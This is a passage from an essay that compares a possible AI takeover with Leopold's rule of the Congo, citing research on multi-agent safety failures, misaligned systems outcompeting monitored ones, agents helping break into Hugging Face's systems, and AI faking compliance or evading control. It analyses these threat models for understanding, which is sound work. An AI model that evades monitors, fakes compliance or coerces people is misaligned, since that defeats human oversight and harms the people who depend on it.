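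The teams' programs generally missed more patients than the single agents' programs did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower. For two older models, the gap was 5 points or less. Across tasks, more capable models did not do consistently better or worse. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as somebody else's responsibility. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down what safety required.

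These models had been trained to behave well, and the task had nothing to do with ruling people, so the experiment gives little direct evidence about a misaligned AI. It does show that identical copies may not act as one. If each copy were responsible only for its own mine or building site, an AI made up of thousands of copies might wear out a workforce it wanted to keep. Abir similarly made no agent responsible for keeping the villagers alive. An AI could presumably fix this by giving one copy that job, but only if it noticed the problem in time.

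Copies can also cooperate very effectively. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI might therefore control its forces much better than Leopold controlled his, which would reduce accidental violence but make deliberate violence more effective.

Competition among AIs raises another difficulty. Mohseni considers what happens if the systems that keep the most resources spread fastest. Suppose well-behaved systems leave 20 per cent of their resources to people, while monitors catch 30 per cent of misaligned systems and take half of what those have. A misaligned system then loses 15 per cent on average, less than well-behaved systems give up, so the misaligned ones gradually take over. Abir's commissions had likewise favoured agents who stripped their vines.

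### Strikes, chokepoints and people's own dependence

The fifth premise is that people can leave or withhold their work. They can currently do much more, because they own the chip factories and power stations and can switch systems off. But this leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere. ASML has a lot of it, while a builder who could be replaced by builders in twenty other countries has very little. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group controls everything the AI depends on. Even without the AI's goodwill, the group's members remain better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else needs that goodwill much sooner.

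Lo and Zhao examine a more widely shared form of leverage. In their model, failures sometimes damage many related AI systems at once, and people help to restore them. If people mainly restore the systems that have helped them, helpful systems do better in the long run, even though helping puts them at some disadvantage. Dependence alone does not produce this result, because people must also be able to tell helpful systems from selfish ones accurately enough. Otherwise, selfish systems get the same support without the burden of helping. Congolese villagers could not choose whom to support, because a village that owed rubber to a brutal agent could not deliver it to a milder one instead.

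Even people who could tell the difference might not bother to check how an AI behaves. Checking takes time, while everyone benefits from better AI, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. Congolese villages faced a harsher form of this problem when they considered refusing to collect rubber.

People lose all this leverage if AI no longer needs their work. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on who would benefit from AI that could do any job, points out that strikes are useless when nobody wants the strikers' labour. It also argues that revolts would fail against a robot army that never hesitated to shoot.

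People are meanwhile becoming dependent on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists this among the reasons an off switch may not be enough. If hospitals, power grids and food supplies relied on AI, shutting it down could badly harm the people who ordered it. The Congolese were less dependent on their rulers. They grew their own food, had lived without the rubber companies and could in principle do so again, but this did not protect them. A city that could not feed itself without AI would have a far worse alternative to relying on it.

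### How far an AI would resemble Leopold

The greatest difference between the two cases is who has the weapons. Leopold's side had an army, while the villagers had few modern guns and no say in the law. AI systems start out inside human companies and states, where people decide which systems to run, supply their electricity and make the laws. The villagers never had comparable power over Leopold, so the Congo is a poor guide to what will happen with AI as it exists today. It becomes relevant only if an AI first gains the power to coerce people on a large scale.

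Human control can weaken. Lo and Zhao find that severe penalties for bad behaviour can backfire when tests are imperfect, because AI systems may then gain more by faking compliance or evading control than by complying. In their model, good behaviour established through control also fades after control ends, unless something else rewards it. Cotra imagines a later stage at which every country relies on an automated military. People still have a chance to prevent AI from becoming as powerful as the Congo's rulers were, which the villagers there never had with their rulers.

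The analogy may fit people who control AI better than it fits AI itself. Mohseni notes that if AI remains an obedient tool, what matters is how much its controllers care about everyone else. Leopold had to rely on soldiers who could mutiny and on Europeans who were hard to supervise. A ruler with AI soldiers and officials could avoid most of these problems. He might still need some workers for a while, and being human would not guarantee that he treated them well.

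Racism, fear and cruelty also shaped the violence in the Congo, and there is no obvious reason to expect them in an AI that was merely indifferent to people. Such an AI might not commit the kinds of violence that brought the Free State no income. But indifference would not stop it from using violence that was profitable, as much of the violence in the Congo was.

A capable AI would also probably make fewer mistakes than Abir's agents. It could count the vines, try different wages and notice when hungry workers produced less. It might find that cooperation was more profitable than Leopold's men believed, especially for skilled work. But force was profitable for Abir for years, and paid trade might not have earned the company as much during its lease. A more competent owner with the same aims would have caused fewer needless deaths, but might still have used force.
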